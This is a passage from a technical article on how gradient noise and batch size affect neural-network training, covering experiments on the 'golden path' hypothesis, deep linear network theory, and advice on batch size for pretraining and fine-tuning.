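In multi-pass training, large-batch runs had lower test loss at first but levelled off at a higher loss than small-batch runs. In single-pass training, the larger-batch runs, which had less noise, had lower loss at every step. The one remaining advantage of small batches was that they needed less computation to reach a given loss. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of images seen, larger batches did worse because they had taken fewer steps.

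The authors interpret the multi-pass result as noise helping the weights escape bad local minima, but repetition could also explain it. GPT-2-small trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, so a batch of 512 sequences covers the 100-million-token subset about every 95 steps, and a batch of 64 about every 760. At equal step counts, the large-batch run has seen the same text eight times as often and may have started to memorise it sooner. Comparing the runs at equal training loss would help separate the two explanations.

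### Returning to the golden path

A lower loss in the less noisy runs does not by itself establish the golden path, because the noisy runs might have followed a different path into a worse region. Vyas and colleagues tested this by reducing the noise partway through training. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, then switched to batches of 512 at the same learning rate. The loss dropped sharply and then followed nearly the same curve as a run that had used batches of 512 from the start, shifted to the right. Judged by its loss, the noisy run had only fallen behind. When they switched in the other direction, the loss jumped and then followed the curve of a noisy run. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m and ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet behaved similarly.

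Two networks can have the same loss and compute different functions, so the researchers also compared predictions. Their measure was the total variation distance between the probabilities p and q that two models assign to the possible answers:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If one model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each, the distance between the models is 0.2. The researchers averaged this distance over the test data and compared models at equal loss. Soon after they cut the noise, the distance between a formerly noisy model and a low-noise model was almost the same as that between two low-noise models trained from different random starts. Models that stayed noisy remained farther away. Runs on CIFAR-5m that shared a starting point gave the same result.

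This is good evidence that noise has no lasting effect on what the network computes beyond the ordinary difference between random seeds. But two seeds normally lead to different places in weight space, so the comparison could miss a change of basin that affects predictions no more than a change of seed does. Vyas and colleagues say that the hypothesis, at least in its simple form, fails in weight space because networks can have reordered or inactive neurons. The noisy run may well end in another basin, but the experiment makes it unlikely that this basin is better.

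Other limits concern the set-up:

- Ten epochs of augmented ImageNet only imitate a single pass, since the network sees ten versions of each photograph.
- The noise-free path is an extrapolation, because even batches of 512 are noisy.
- The tests changed the batch size at a fixed learning rate, so they leave exploration by long steps untouched.
- The authors acknowledge simple landscapes in which the hypothesis is false, because noise does help the weights leave a sharp minimum.

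The result was not inevitable, even though single-pass training has no gap between training and test loss to close. Vyas and colleagues found that a small amount of weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, lowered the test loss of their ResNet-18 in single-pass training. The choice of training method can therefore still change the loss a network reaches, and noise could have changed it too. Their finding about noise is also in some tension with the analysis of Smith, Dherin and colleagues, whose penalty arises within a single epoch. Vyas and colleagues found no sign of such a bias in the networks' predictions.

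### Theory from linear networks

Deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, allow exact calculations. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) compares full-batch training on a fixed dataset with single-pass SGD. In the full-batch equations, one term carries the influence of earlier steps forward and governs the growth of the gap between training and test loss. The single-pass equations lack that term. In single-pass training, the noise at one step is uncorrelated with the noise at the next, and it adds variance.

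Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied how noise affects the order of learning. Their network has to reproduce a target matrix, which one can split into independent patterns, each with a strength s. Training from small weights picks up the strongest pattern first and pauses on a plateau before each new one. For two layers and no noise, the learned amount w of each pattern obeys

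dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

so w grows slowly while it is tiny, then quickly, and stops at s. If the network's weights stay aligned with the patterns, the noise in w has a variance proportional to

(η/B)(s − w)²w²

when the labels are exact. This is largest when the network has half learned the pattern, and it vanishes once learning is complete. In the experiments, SGD learned the patterns in the same order as gradient descent but took longer. The authors conclude that noise affects the timing of each stage and leaves the sequence alone, and the final result is the same as without noise. Persistent errors in the labels change only the end state, where w then fluctuates around a value close to s.

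These results agree with the golden path hypothesis, but a linear network is an easy case for it. With the idealised inputs in this analysis, only one function reaches the lowest loss, so noise cannot lead training to a better one. The strongest evidence for real networks is still the experiments of Vyas and colleagues.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The evidence does not support adding noise to reach a better basin when a language model is pretrained on text it sees only once. The batch size can then be chosen for efficiency. A smaller batch allows more steps on the same text, and a larger one makes better use of parallel hardware. Raising the batch size late in training should recover most of the progress lost to noise up to then, as it did for GPT-2-small. That model is tiny by current standards, and its batch sizes differed only eightfold, so applying this recommendation to a model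 with hundreds of billions of weights is an extrapolation.

The recommendation also weakens the more times developers train on the same text, because small batches eventually performed better in the multi-pass runs of Vyas and colleagues. They did not test how many passes this takes.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset usually involves multiple passes over the data. Vyas and colleagues suggest that small batches may be important when data are scarce, even if they leave part of the processor idle, but their experiments did not include fine-tuning. Any gain from small batches would more plausibly come from a penalty-like effect within one basin than from exploration, since most fine-tuning runs in the BERT experiments of Juneja and colleagues stayed in the basin where they started. An engineer who cannot use small batches could try an explicit gradient penalty, which requires at least one extra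 gradient computation per step.
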